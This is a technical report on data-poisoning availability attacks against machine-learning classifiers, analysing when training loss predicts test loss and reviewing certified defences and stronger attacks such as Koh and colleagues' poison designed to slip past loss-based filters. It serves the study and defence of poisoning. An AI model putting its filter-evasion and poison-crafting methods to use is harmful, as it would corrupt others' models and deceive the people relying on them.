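# Training loss as a proxy for generalisation in data-poisoning attacks on overparameterised models

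## Data poisoning, training loss and generalisation

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. Developers take much of this data from scraped web pages, open datasets and outside vendors, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that such collections are too large for anyone to inspect every item in practice. Someone who controls a few of the sources can therefore influence the model without access to its code.

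Some data-poisoning attacks aim only to raise a model's error on unseen data. Predicting how a given set of poisoned examples will affect that error takes a great deal of computation, so a common simplification is to use the model's loss on its own training data instead. This proxy is reasonably well justified for some kinds of model, but it can fail for models that can fit any training set perfectly.

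### Training loss and test loss

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples with the correct answers attached and returns a model that gives answers for other examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a shopper at a market stall who has recorded the colour and softness of some mangoes and whether each one was good, and wants a rule for judging the mangoes still on display. Such a rule is a classifier, a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list.

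The obvious measure of a classifier is its classification error, the share of examples it labels wrongly. Error is hard to minimise directly because a small change to the model usually leaves every predicted label the same, so it doesn't show which way to adjust next. Training algorithms therefore mostly use a loss function, a penalty that grows gradually as a prediction gets worse. The standard loss for support vector machines, a family of linear classifiers, is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *ys*), where *y* is the true label (+1 or −1) and *s* is the model's score. Logistic regression and most neural networks use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

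In an invented example, two good mangoes get scores of 2 and 0.5, and two bad ones get −1.5 and 0.3. The hinge losses are 0, 0.5, 0 and 1.3, which average 0.45. Only the last mango has a score on the wrong side of zero, so the classification error is 25%. If the algorithm then raises the second mango's score to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the average loss drops to 0.325 but the error stays at 25%.

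Choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples is empirical risk minimisation. Practitioners usually call the minimised quantity training error or training loss, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). What the shopper cares about is the test loss, which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, write as

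$$\mathbf{L}(\theta) = \mathbf{E}_{(x,y)\sim p^*}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right],$$

the expected loss of a model with parameters θ on an example from the true distribution *p*\*. Nobody knows *p*\*, so in practice people estimate test loss on held-out data, meaning clean examples that played no part in training.

If a model is chosen before the data are examined, its average loss on a large sample is close to its test loss. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the model for its low loss on that sample, so the training loss tends to underestimate the test loss. The size of the gap depends on how flexibly the model can fit its data.

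Loss also differs from classification error. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, score their attacker by classification error on test data, while their victim minimises a hinge loss. The two usually rise together, but a few examples with very large losses can raise the average loss while nearly every predicted label stays correct.

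### Models that fit every training point

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives a standard example of a very flexible model, a neural network with 1,649,402 parameters trained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network labels all 50,000 training images correctly, with or without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting, here random cropping of the images and a penalty on large parameter values). Its accuracy on new photographs is 85.75% without regularisation and 89.05% with both techniques.

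A model interpolates its training data when it fits every point, so that training loss is zero or nearly zero. The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size that allows a perfect fit, and an overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to interpolate.

Whether a model is past that threshold depends on its number of parameters relative to the amount of data, not on the parameter count alone. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) recounts Thomas Cover's 1965 result for the simplest case, a linear threshold classifier with *d* parameters and *n* randomly labelled points. A perfect fit typically exists when *n* is below about 2*d* and typically does not when *n* is above it.

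Language models in their first, general stage of training are often far from interpolating their training data. The model in *Nothing from Something* (2026) has 124 million parameters, some 75 times as many as the photograph classifier, and it finished training with a loss of 2.99. That corresponds to giving the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about one in twenty. The published batch sizes imply that it processed roughly 48 billion tokens. Larger models do not necessarily come closer to a perfect fit, because their developers also use more data. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives 15 trillion training tokens for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.64 bits per parameter. As a rough extrapolation, LLaMA3 would then have about 0.002 bits of memory per training token.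 The same model might well interpolate a few thousand examples in a later round of training, so whether a model interpolates depends on both the model and the dataset.

Parameter counts can also understate a model's capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(α*x*), which has one parameter but unlimited capacity because, for any number of suitably placed points, some value of α reproduces any given labelling.

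Whether training loss can reach zero also depends on the loss function. In survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, some event times are missing from the data, and no model can reproduce them. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) therefore places the threshold where training loss reaches the lowest value that any model size allows, whether or not that value is zero. The problem is milder in logistic regression, where the loss approaches zero only as the coefficients grow without limit. A penalty on large coefficients therefore keeps the training loss above zero even when a line separates the classes perfectly. When a model's training loss cannot reach zero, poisoned data can change it.

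### Availability attacks and two threat models

An availability attack, also called an indiscriminate attack, tries to lower a model's overall accuracy on ordinary new data. Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack. A targeted attack tries to make the model mislabel a particular example or small group of examples. A backdoor attack makes the model err on any input that carries a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. Training loss might serve as a proxy only for availability attacks, because only they aim to raise overall test loss.

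Researchers give the attacker one of two powers. Under injection, the attacker adds ε*n* poisoned points to a clean training set of *n* points, where ε is a small fraction, but cannot change the existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case, because systems constantly take in new reviews and user feedback, while editing old records would require unauthorised access. Small fractions can greatly increase the test error of linear models. By adding 3% poisoned data, Koh and colleagues raised the test error of a support vector machine from 3% to 24% on a spam-detection dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, even though the victim filtered out suspicious-looking points before training.

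In whole-set perturbation, the attacker slightly changes most or all of the training inputs and keeps their labels. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) formalises "slightly" as a cap on how much any coordinate of an input, such as a pixel's brightness, may change. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, regard this as less plausible for an outside attacker, who would need control of the victim's database. It better suits a data owner who alters photographs before publishing them so that nobody can usefully train on them. Researchers call the altered data unlearnable examples.

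The two settings behave so differently that results from one do not carry over to the other. An attacker who only adds points can never poison the whole training set; even with as many poisoned points as clean ones, half the set is untouched. Using one perturbation method on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues found that a network with 94.95% accuracy after clean training still reached 85.77% when four fifths of its training images were perturbed, but only 16.65% when all of them were. This suggests that a clean fifth of the dataset is enough for the network to learn most of the task.

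### The two-level objective

Write *D*<sub>c</sub> for the clean training set, *D*<sub>p</sub> for the poison, *V* for held-out clean data and *w* for the model's parameters. The injector's problem is then

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(V, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; L(D_c \cup D_p,\, w).$$

The inner line is the victim's training run on the full dataset. The outer line is the attacker's objective, which is the trained model's loss on held-out data. This is a bilevel problem. Lu and colleagues also describe it as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds. The game is non-zero-sum because the two players optimise different functions. In a whole-set perturbation, the victim trains on *D*<sub>p</sub> alone, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

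The expense comes from the way poison enters the outer line. Held-out loss is a function of the held-out examples and the model, and the poisoned points appear nowhere in it. They act only through *w*\*, the retrained parameters. An attacker who wants to know whether shifting a poisoned point would help has to apply the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L(V, w^*)}{\partial D_p} = \frac{\partial L(V, w^*)}{\partial w^*}\,\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial D_p}.$$

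The first factor on the right is routine to compute. The second measures how the result of an entire training run would change if the poison changed slightly. Computing it exactly involves inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For the CIFAR-10 network above, that matrix would have about 2.7 trillion entries.

Approximations help but remain slow. Lu and colleagues timed the back-gradient attack, an earlier method that replaces full retraining with a limited number of training steps. Producing 3% poison for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, took 27 hours against logistic regression, 239 hours against a three-layer neural network and 2,153 hours (about three months) against a small convolutional network. Their own method cut the last figure to 75 hours, but needed 162 hours on eight processors for a deeper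 network on CIFAR-10.

Optimising a poisoning attack is hard even for mathematically simple models. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study logistic regression with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. The penalty guarantees that the victim's training has exactly one solution, so they can replace the inner minimisation with the condition that its gradient equals zero, which reduces the two-level problem to a single level. However, the condition still multiplies the unknown poison by the unknown coefficients, and on eight datasets their solver had difficulty certifying that it had found the best possible attack.

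*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) attributes the growing appeal of heuristic attacks to this computational burden. Maximising the victim's training loss is one way to avoid the burden, since the poisoned points appear directly in that loss.

### Four quantities under one name

"Training loss" has at least four meanings in this literature, and arguments about the proxy go wrong when the meaning changes partway through. The table distinguishes them using invented numbers for a case with 100 clean points, 3 poisoned points, and an earlier model that the victim trained on the clean points alone.

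| Quantity | Points | Model | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined training loss | clean and poisoned | retrained on both | 0.55 |
| Clean loss | clean | retrained on both | 0.40 |
| Poison loss | poisoned | retrained on both | 5.00 |
| Loss under a fixed model | poisoned | trained earlier, never updated | 10.00 |

The first three obey a simple rule. If one follows Steinhardt and colleagues and divides the summed loss by the number of clean points, then

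combined training loss = clean loss + ε × poison loss,

which here is 0.40 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.55. (Dividing by all 103 points gives 0.53.) The victim minimises this sum, often with a penalty on large parameters added, and has no way of seeing the two parts separately without knowing which points are poison.

Steinhardt and colleagues use "training loss" for both the clean loss and the combined loss in a single sentence, and their argument depends on the qualifier attached each time. In Costa and colleagues' attack, the attacker maximises clean loss while the victim minimises combined loss plus the penalty. This makes the attack a two-level problem, although it is scored on clean training points rather than held-out data. Poison loss can be high or low. Koh and colleagues built effective attacks in which the poisoned points have low loss under the poisoned model, so a defender who discards high-loss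 points does not catch them.

The last row of the table involves no retraining. Some whole-set perturbations, known as error-maximising noise, raise the loss of the altered inputs under a frozen model. A victim who then trains on those inputs may fit them easily, so a high value in this row is not evidence of a high value in any other row. Error-minimising noise is designed to produce low training loss from the start, and it can still ruin a model.

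### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is test loss minus clean loss. Rearranging the definition gives

test loss = clean loss + generalisation gap.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the identity "tautological, yet important". It holds for every model, poisoned or not, because it only rearranges the definition of the generalisation gap. If the retrained model in the table has a test loss of 0.46, its gap is 0.06.

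When an attack perturbs the victim's whole training set, no clean points remain, so the combined training loss equals the poison loss. One can still measure clean loss on the original inputs, but the victim never trained on them, so training does not guarantee that this loss is low.

For injection, combined training loss is a useful proxy only if maximising it can be expected to increase the damage the attacker wants. Combined training loss is clean loss plus ε times poison loss, while the damage is clean loss plus the generalisation gap. The two sums share only the clean loss, and how much of any increase in combined training loss falls on that term depends on the victim's retraining.

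## The argument for maximising training loss

The standard justification for the proxy comes from work on defence. Steinhardt and colleagues sought an upper bound on the damage any availability attack could do to a given defended model, because testing the defence against known attacks cannot rule out a better one. Maximising training loss gave them such a bound, subject to some approximations.

In their set-up, the victim first discards every training point outside a feasible set, which contains the inputs and labels that the victim's filter accepts as normal. The victim then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows both the clean data and the victim's algorithm, and injects ε*n* points. The attacker places all of them inside the feasible set, since the victim would discard any outside it.

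### From test loss to combined loss

Write *C*(θ) for the clean loss of a model with parameters θ, and *P*(θ) for its poison loss. The core of the argument fits on one line:

$$\mathbf{L}(\theta) \;\approx\; C(\theta) \;\le\; C(\theta) + \varepsilon P(\theta).$$

The first step replaces test loss with clean loss. This needs some defence, because the attacker chooses the poison after seeing the clean data, and the victim's parameters depend on both. A guarantee for a model chosen in advance is therefore not enough. Steinhardt and colleagues rely on uniform convergence, a kind of result that covers every model in a class at once and so covers whichever one the attacker induces the victim to learn. Take linear models whose parameter vector has length at most ρ, and inputs of length at most *R*. For losses such as the hinge loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such model satisfies

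$$\left|\mathbf{L}(\theta) - C(\theta)\right| \;\le\; \rho R\left(\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

The product ρ*R* is the largest score that any of these models can give to an input. Regularisation keeps ρ small, and a larger dataset shrinks the bracket. If the right-hand side is small, an attack that produces a high test loss must also produce a high clean loss. This rules out "overfitting attacks", which would raise test loss while leaving training loss low.

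The following calculation is not in the paper. MNIST-1-7, a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, has 13,007 training images. At 95% confidence, the formula allows a gap of about 0.03 if ρ*R* is 1 and about 0.28 if ρ*R* is 10. A support vector machine trained on clean MNIST-1-7 has a test loss of 0.03, so a bound of 0.28 would be too loose to be much use, although the real gap might be far smaller. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that the first step "could potentially be invalid due to overfitting" and rely on appropriate regularisation to justify it. A model that can fit any training set is the extreme case, because its loss on clean training data can be near zero whatever its test loss.

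Koh and colleagues restate the derivation and add that the test data must come from the same distribution as the clean training data. This condition limits the argument to availability attacks.

The second step adds ε times the poison loss. The hinge and logistic losses are never negative, so this cannot lower the total. The step is valid for any amount of data and any type of model, including a badly overfitted neural network. But it does not limit how much the total rises. The bound is tight if the trained model fits the poison well, and it can be very loose otherwise.

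As a third approximation, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the victim trains on all the clean points, although the filter discards some of them along with the poison. They expect this to make little difference unless the filter is so aggressive that it removes important clean data. The assumption is not obviously mild, because their illustrations set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter discards roughly 30% of it. The argument needs this approximation only when there is a filter, to ensure that the attacker's objective and the victim's include the same clean points.

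### One function for both players

With combined loss in place of held-out loss, the attacker wants the trained model to have the highest possible value of *C* + ε*P*. The victim has chosen the parameters that make this same sum as small as possible. Its value at the trained model is therefore simply its minimum, and the attacker's problem becomes

$$\mathbf{M} = \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\; \min_{\theta}\; \left[\,C(\theta) + \varepsilon P(\theta)\,\right],$$

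where *F* is the feasible set. Steinhardt and colleagues call **M** the minimax loss. If the approximations hold, no attack can push the test loss much above it.

The gain in tractability is large, and a standard piece of calculus explains part of it. Write *S*(*D*<sub>p</sub>, θ) for the sum in brackets and θ\* for the parameters that minimise it. The effect of moving the poison slightly is

$$\frac{dS}{dD_p} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial D_p} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta^*}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dD_p}.$$

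The last factor makes the two-level problem computationally demanding, but here its multiplier is zero, because θ\* minimises *S* and the slope at a smooth minimum is zero. The attacker can therefore ignore how the parameters would shift and consider only the direct effect of the poison on the loss. If the objective is held-out loss, the multiplier is generally not zero, because the victim did not minimise held-out loss.

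The cancellation requires the two functions to match exactly. If the victim also minimises a penalty on large parameters, the attacker's objective has to include the same penalty, as it does in Koh and colleagues' version. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid the issue by capping the length of the parameter vector.

### Swapping min and max

Computing **M** directly would still mean retraining the model for each candidate set of poison. The way round this is to reverse the order of play, so that the victim commits to a model and the attacker responds. Whoever moves second has more information, so the attacker can do no worse under the new order:

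$$\mathbf{M} \;\le\; \min_{\theta} U(\theta), \qquad U(\theta) = C(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

Against a fixed model, the attacker does best by putting all the poison at the single feasible point with the highest loss. For a linear classifier, this point is often easy to compute. Any model θ gives a valid upper bound *U*(θ) on **M**, so the remaining task is to find the model with the lowest bound.

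Convexity makes that search reliable. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The hinge loss of a linear classifier is convex in the parameters. Sums and maxima of convex functions are also convex, so *U* is convex, even if the feasible set is irregular or consists of separate points.

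Convexity also removes the advantage of moving second. In rock-paper-scissors, the second player can always win unless the first hedges by mixing moves. A victim with a convex loss can hedge by averaging models, since the average of several models has a loss no higher than the average of their losses. The attacker can hedge by spreading the poison over several locations. Many poisoned points can approximate almost any mixture, so the value of the game is nearly the same whichever player moves first.

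Steinhardt and colleagues compute that value with an online-learning algorithm, which updates a model as new examples arrive. In each round, the algorithm finds the feasible point that the current model fits worst, records *U* for that model, and then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and the new point. After ε*n* rounds, the lowest recorded value, *U*\*, is an upper bound on **M**, and the collected points form a candidate attack.

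The quality of that attack depends on the algorithm's regret, the difference between the total loss of the successive models and the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. The average loss of the successive models is an average of values of *U*, so it is at least *U*\*. The best single model in hindsight is the one that the victim would get by training on the clean data and all the collected points. Therefore

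$$U^* - \left(\text{combined loss after training on the candidate attack}\right) \;\le\; \text{average regret}.$$

No attack can produce a combined loss above **M**, and *U*\* cannot be below **M**, so **M** lies between the candidate attack's combined loss and *U*\*. For convex losses, some algorithms have average regret that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so with enough poisoned points the upper bound is close to the candidate attack's loss.

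Both of these quantities are training losses. When they are equal, the attack is close to the best possible one at raising combined loss, but its effect on test loss must be measured separately on clean test data. The guarantee also fails for non-convex losses, including those of ordinary neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that an attacker might then steer training into a bad local minimum, leaving the victim with a worse model than the minimisation in **M** assumes. They think the method might still generate useful attacks in such cases, but without the certificate.

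### Results for support vector machines

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to support vector machines on MNIST-1-7 and on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from an existing neural network. The victim used an oracle defence, which knew the true centre of each class. It discarded points that were too far from their class centre, either in straight-line distance or along the line joining the two centres. Real defenders don't know the true centres, but the oracle is a useful test case because poison cannot shift them.

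With up to 30% poison, the upper bound on the loss stayed below 0.1 on both datasets. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so an upper bound on the average hinge loss also bounds the classification error. The resulting certified upper bounds on error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. None of the attacks tested pushed the error above 4%.

The second step of the derivation introduced little error here. Except at small values of ε, the trained model fitted the poison almost perfectly, and its clean loss nearly equalled its combined loss. According to the authors, this happened because any point that could pass the filter was easy to fit without harming the rest of the model.

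They also compared their candidate attack with two alternatives. One inserted copies of clean points with the opposite label, but this was too weak. The other used gradient steps to raise test loss directly. It also did less damage than the candidate attack, apparently because it got stuck in local optima. This is a practical argument for using training loss as the proxy, since an attacker may do better with an approximate objective that is easy to optimise than with the right objective and a poor search.

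Text was much easier to attack. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the oracle filter. The dataset has 25,000 training reviews and 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant words, each an extra dimension, gave the attacker more room inside the feasible set without increasing the distance between the two classes.

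The certificate was also less informative on text. Each word in a real document appears a whole number of times, a constraint that makes the optimisation much harder. The upper bound ignored this constraint, but the attack had to satisfy it and was constructed using approximate methods. This left a wide gap between the two on both IMDB and the Enron spam dataset, so it was unclear whether a much stronger attack existed or the bound was loose.

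A realistic filter must estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. Against such a filter on MNIST-1-7, a 30% attack moved the estimated centres far enough to let more harmful points through, and test error rose from 1% to 40%. On Dogfish it rose from 1% to 22%. MNIST-1-7 remained safe at 5% poison or less, with a training loss of at most 0.12. The 7% certificate therefore applies to the oracle filter, not to filters of the same design that could be built in practice. The bound and the attack are also no longer guaranteed to meet, because the feasible set now changes with the poison.

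Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, later examined why the datasets differ so much in their vulnerability to poisoning. They ran four leading attacks, including a min-max attack and one that used gradients of the test loss, on linear models with 3% poison and no filter. In most cases the attacks performed similarly on a given dataset, but the highest increase in a support vector machine's test error was under 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, about 9 on Dogfish and over 30 on Enron. Their theoretical analysis attributes resistance to well-separated classes, low variation within each class and a small set of permitted poison points. For these linear models, the choice between training loss and test loss seems to have mattered less than the dataset.

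### Later certificates

More recent certificates mostly avoid the training-loss argument. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, follow the parameters instead. At every training step, their method computes a range for each parameter that contains every value it could have reached under any permitted poisoning. The final ranges define a set Θ of possible trained models, and the harm cannot exceed the worst loss within that set:

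$$\max_{\text{permitted datasets}} J(\text{trained model}) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta).$$

Here *J* can be the loss on any dataset, including held-out data, so the method does not need to assume that test loss is close to clean loss. The loss also does not have to be convex. However, the ranges can become very wide. In its fastest form, the method assumes that the worst cases for all parameters can occur together, and its guarantees weaken for larger networks and for tasks with many classes. The guarantees also assume a fixed starting point and a fixed order of training examples.

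Other certificates require the victim to train many models. In partition aggregation, the victim splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. If 70 of 100 models vote for one class and 30 for another, changing any 19 training labels cannot reverse the result, because each label affects only one model. On MNIST, this approach gave stronger guarantees against changed labels than Sosnin and colleagues' Abstract Gradient Training in every case they compared. However, it used 3,000 models and about 20 hours of computation, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

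The vote count assumes that one changed label is enough to flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label changes each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10 with very wide networks, this method with ten partitions certified up to 26.5% more label changes, at the median, than the older method did with 1,000 partitions. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses a related method, randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over models trained on randomly sampled and altered versions of the data. Both methods certify that individual predictions will not change, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues bounded average test loss.

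*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) tackles the original problem directly, writing the poison, every training step and the final test error into a single optimisation problem. As in the 2017 method, any feasible solution is an attack and the solver's upper bound is a certificate, but both now concern test error. The method scales poorly. For a linear model with 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels.

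### A bound and a ranking

A defender can use training loss as an approximate upper bound on test loss if it is never much below test loss. If the highest training loss that any attack can cause is low, the harm is then guaranteed to be limited. This guarantee holds even if training loss is far above test loss for some attacks, although a very loose bound may not be worth having.

An attacker needs training loss to rank attacks in the same order as test loss. The derivation does not establish this, because maximising an upper bound need not maximise the quantity it bounds. Suppose one attack gives a combined loss of 0.9 and a test loss of 0.2, while another gives 0.6 and 0.5. Combined loss is a valid upper bound in both cases, but an attacker who maximises it will pick the first attack, which causes less than half the test loss of the second.

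A bound that is tight for every attack gives an approximate ranking of attacks by test loss. Suppose that combined loss is never below test loss and never more than *g* above it. The attack with the highest combined loss then has a test loss within *g* of the worst possible, because any attack whose test loss was more than *g* higher would also have a higher combined loss. This helps explain the results on images. On MNIST-1-7 under the oracle filter, the worst combined loss was below 0.1, so no other attack could have produced a much higher test loss. No comparably tight bound was available for IMDB, so the attack's success there is an experimental finding that the derivation did not guarantee.

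The ranking can also hold when the bound is very loose. In another invented example, a victim fits a single constant to 100 clean points, all at 0, and 3 poisoned points, all at *a*, using squared loss. The best constant is the mean, 3*a*/103. If new clean data are also at 0, the generalisation gap is zero and the first step of the derivation is exact. The two losses, with the combined loss divided by the number of clean points, are

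$$\text{test loss} = \left(\frac{3a}{103}\right)^2, \qquad \text{combined loss} = \frac{3a^2}{103}.$$

At *a* = 10, the test loss is about 0.085 and the combined loss is about 2.91. Almost all of the difference comes from the poisoned points, which the constant barely fits. The bound therefore overstates the harm by a factor of about 34. But both losses grow with *a*², so an attacker who moves the three points outwards to raise the combined loss also raises the test loss.

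That agreement depends on the three points staying together. If the attacker can place each one anywhere between −10 and 10, the combined loss peaks at 2.99, with two points at one end and one at the other. The poisoned points then largely cancel out, and the test loss is about 0.009, a ninth of what it was with all three at 10.

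## High training loss that does little harm

An attacker can raise the combined training loss without raising the test loss, even when all the poisoned points are close together. This happens when the victim's loss function limits a badly fitted point's influence on the model.

In another invented example, the victim again fits a single constant, but minimises absolute loss, the distance between the constant and each point. The training set has 100 clean points spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 3 poisoned points at some value *a* greater than 1. The constant with the smallest total distance is the median, which is 0 without the poison. The poisoned points move the median up one and a half places in the ordering, to about 0.03. It stays there however large *a* is, because the median depends only on the order of the points.

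| Position of poison, *a* | Clean loss | Poison loss | Combined training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 9.97 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 99.97 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 999.97 | 30.50 | 0.50 |

The derivation behind the proxy holds here. Clean loss almost exactly equals test loss, and combined loss is above both. But an attacker who maximises combined loss will keep moving the poison outwards and gain nothing, because all the extra loss falls on three points that the model never comes close to fitting.

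Pushing the points outwards did raise the test loss under squared loss, because a point's pull on the constant grows with its distance. A remote point can therefore move the constant a long way. Under absolute loss, every point pulls equally hard, so three poisoned points can offset only three clean ones.

Like the absolute loss, the hinge loss on a point can grow without increasing that point's gradient. Koh and colleagues show in an appendix that when a point's hinge loss is positive, its gradient is its input vector, with a sign that depends on the label. The same point therefore contributes the same gradient whether its loss is 2 or 50. A filter that limits the length of the input vectors also limits the gradient from each poisoned point, although the loss on that point can still grow with the model's parameters.

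### A limit on the rise in clean loss

A short calculation, which comes from none of the sources, makes the point more general. Let θ<sub>c</sub> be the model that the victim would get from the clean data alone, and θ̂ the model trained on both clean and poisoned data. Since θ̂ has the lowest possible combined loss, it does at least as well on that measure as θ<sub>c</sub>:

$$C(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon P(\hat\theta) \;\le\; C(\theta_c) + \varepsilon P(\theta_c).$$

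Rearranging gives

$$C(\hat\theta) - C(\theta_c) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\left[\,P(\theta_c) - P(\hat\theta)\,\right].$$

The left-hand side is the rise in clean loss that the poison causes, and it is at most ε times the amount by which retraining reduces the poison loss. Any poison loss that remains after retraining adds to the combined loss but lowers this bound. (If the victim also minimises a penalty on large parameters, the inequality also includes the change in that penalty.) In the median example, retraining reduces the poison loss by 0.03 whatever the value of *a*, so the clean loss can rise by at most 0.0009. It rises by about 0.0004.

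If clean loss tracks test loss, harmful poison must have high loss under the clean model and much lower loss under the poisoned model. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives an extreme case in which, if inputs are unrestricted, one poisoned point can make ordinary linear regression return any parameters the attacker chooses. In Hoang's construction, the final model's loss on that point is exactly one half, however far the model has moved, so almost none of the damage shows up as poison loss.

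### The basic min-max attack

Koh and colleagues identified this weakness in the basic min-max attack, their name for the earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. They argue that when ε is small, the attack's search for the worst-fitted points may pick ones that the retrained model still fits badly. If no model can fit both the clean data and the poison well, the victim minimises the combined loss by fitting the clean data and leaving a large loss on the few poisoned points. The combined loss is then high, but the clean loss and test loss may both stay low. This matches the image experiments of Steinhardt and colleagues, where poison loss was noticeable only at small ε.

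High poison loss also makes the attack easier to detect. A loss-based filter trains a preliminary model on all the data and discards the points with the highest loss before final training. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the filter removed 5% of each class and the poison amounted to 3% of the clean data, so the filter could remove most or all of the poison if the poisoned points had the highest losses.

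In Koh and colleagues' tests on the Enron spam data, the basic min-max attack raised test error from about 3% to 10.0% against the loss-based filter. This version of the attack already included their other improvements for word-count data, and it did worse without them. They attribute the weak result to the filter catching the high-loss points. The result is therefore good evidence that high poison loss gets an attack detected, but it is not direct evidence that the same points would have done little harm if the victim had kept them. Koh and colleagues present that only as a possibility.

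In their repair, the attacker first finds a harmful model, one with a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean training data, and then searches only among poisoned points that this model would fit well. The victim can now reduce the poison loss by moving towards the harmful model, which raises the clean loss. This addresses both weaknesses, because poison that the final model fits well is also harder for a loss-based filter to find.

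The harmful model cannot be arbitrarily bad, because if its clean loss is too high, a small fraction of poison cannot compensate and some other model will have a lower combined loss. But Koh and colleagues found that attacks that aimed for a very harmful model and fell short sometimes did more damage than attacks that exactly reached a less harmful one.

In the paper's summary comparison, the improved attack reached a test error of 23.7% on Enron. The filter used is not named there, so this figure may not be directly comparable with the 10.0%. Koh and colleagues say they score each attack by its lowest test error across five filters, including the loss-based filter. If the summary follows that rule, the improved attack reached at least 23.7% against the loss-based filter, and the repair added at least 13.7 percentage points.

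The loss-based filter still helped after the repair. On the full ten-digit MNIST dataset, where the clean test error was 7.5%, 3% poison raised the error to 15.2% against a filter based on distance from the class centres and to 13.7% against the loss-based filter. On Enron, the loss-based filter became much more effective again when the attacker was wrong about how the victim would train. It significantly reduced the damage when the victim used logistic loss instead of hinge loss, or made only one pass through the data. Poison that one model fits well may have a high loss under a slightly different model.

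Such a filter may catch even less of the poison in an attack on held-out loss. Lu and colleagues tested their two-level attack on MNIST with 3% poison, against a victim who discarded the 3% of training points with the highest loss. The filter reduced the drop in accuracy from 2.79 to 2.56 percentage points for logistic regression, from 1.50 to 1.49 for a three-layer neural network, and from 1.11 to 1.10 for a convolutional network. The drops were small even without the filter, but they show that poison can do most of its damage without having conspicuously high loss, even when the attack has no explicit constraint on detectability.

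### Label noise

Random labelling errors can also produce a high training loss while doing little harm. Suppose a training set has two classes and 20% of its labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A classifier that predicts the true label of every input has a training error of 20% and an error of zero on clean test data. No other rule can be expected to do better on the noisy labels, because true labels outnumber false ones by four to one for every kind of input.

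The effect on test loss depends on the loss function. This report's own figures below assume that 20% of the training labels are wrong and that the model can represent the right rule but cannot memorise individual labels. Under the hinge loss, the best model gives a score of 1 in favour of the true label, so its loss is 0 on each correct label and 2 on each wrong one. Its average training loss is 0.4 and its test loss is 0. Under the logarithmic loss, the best model gives the true label a probability of 0.8. Its training loss is 0.50, and its test loss is 0.22 even though it predicts every test label correctly.

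Real networks can withstand a great deal of label noise. In one of Lu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the attacker added one point with a flipped label for every clean point. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points for the three-layer network and 0.07 for the convolutional one. Lu and colleagues take this as further evidence of the robustness to massive label noise that David Rolnick and colleagues reported in 2017.

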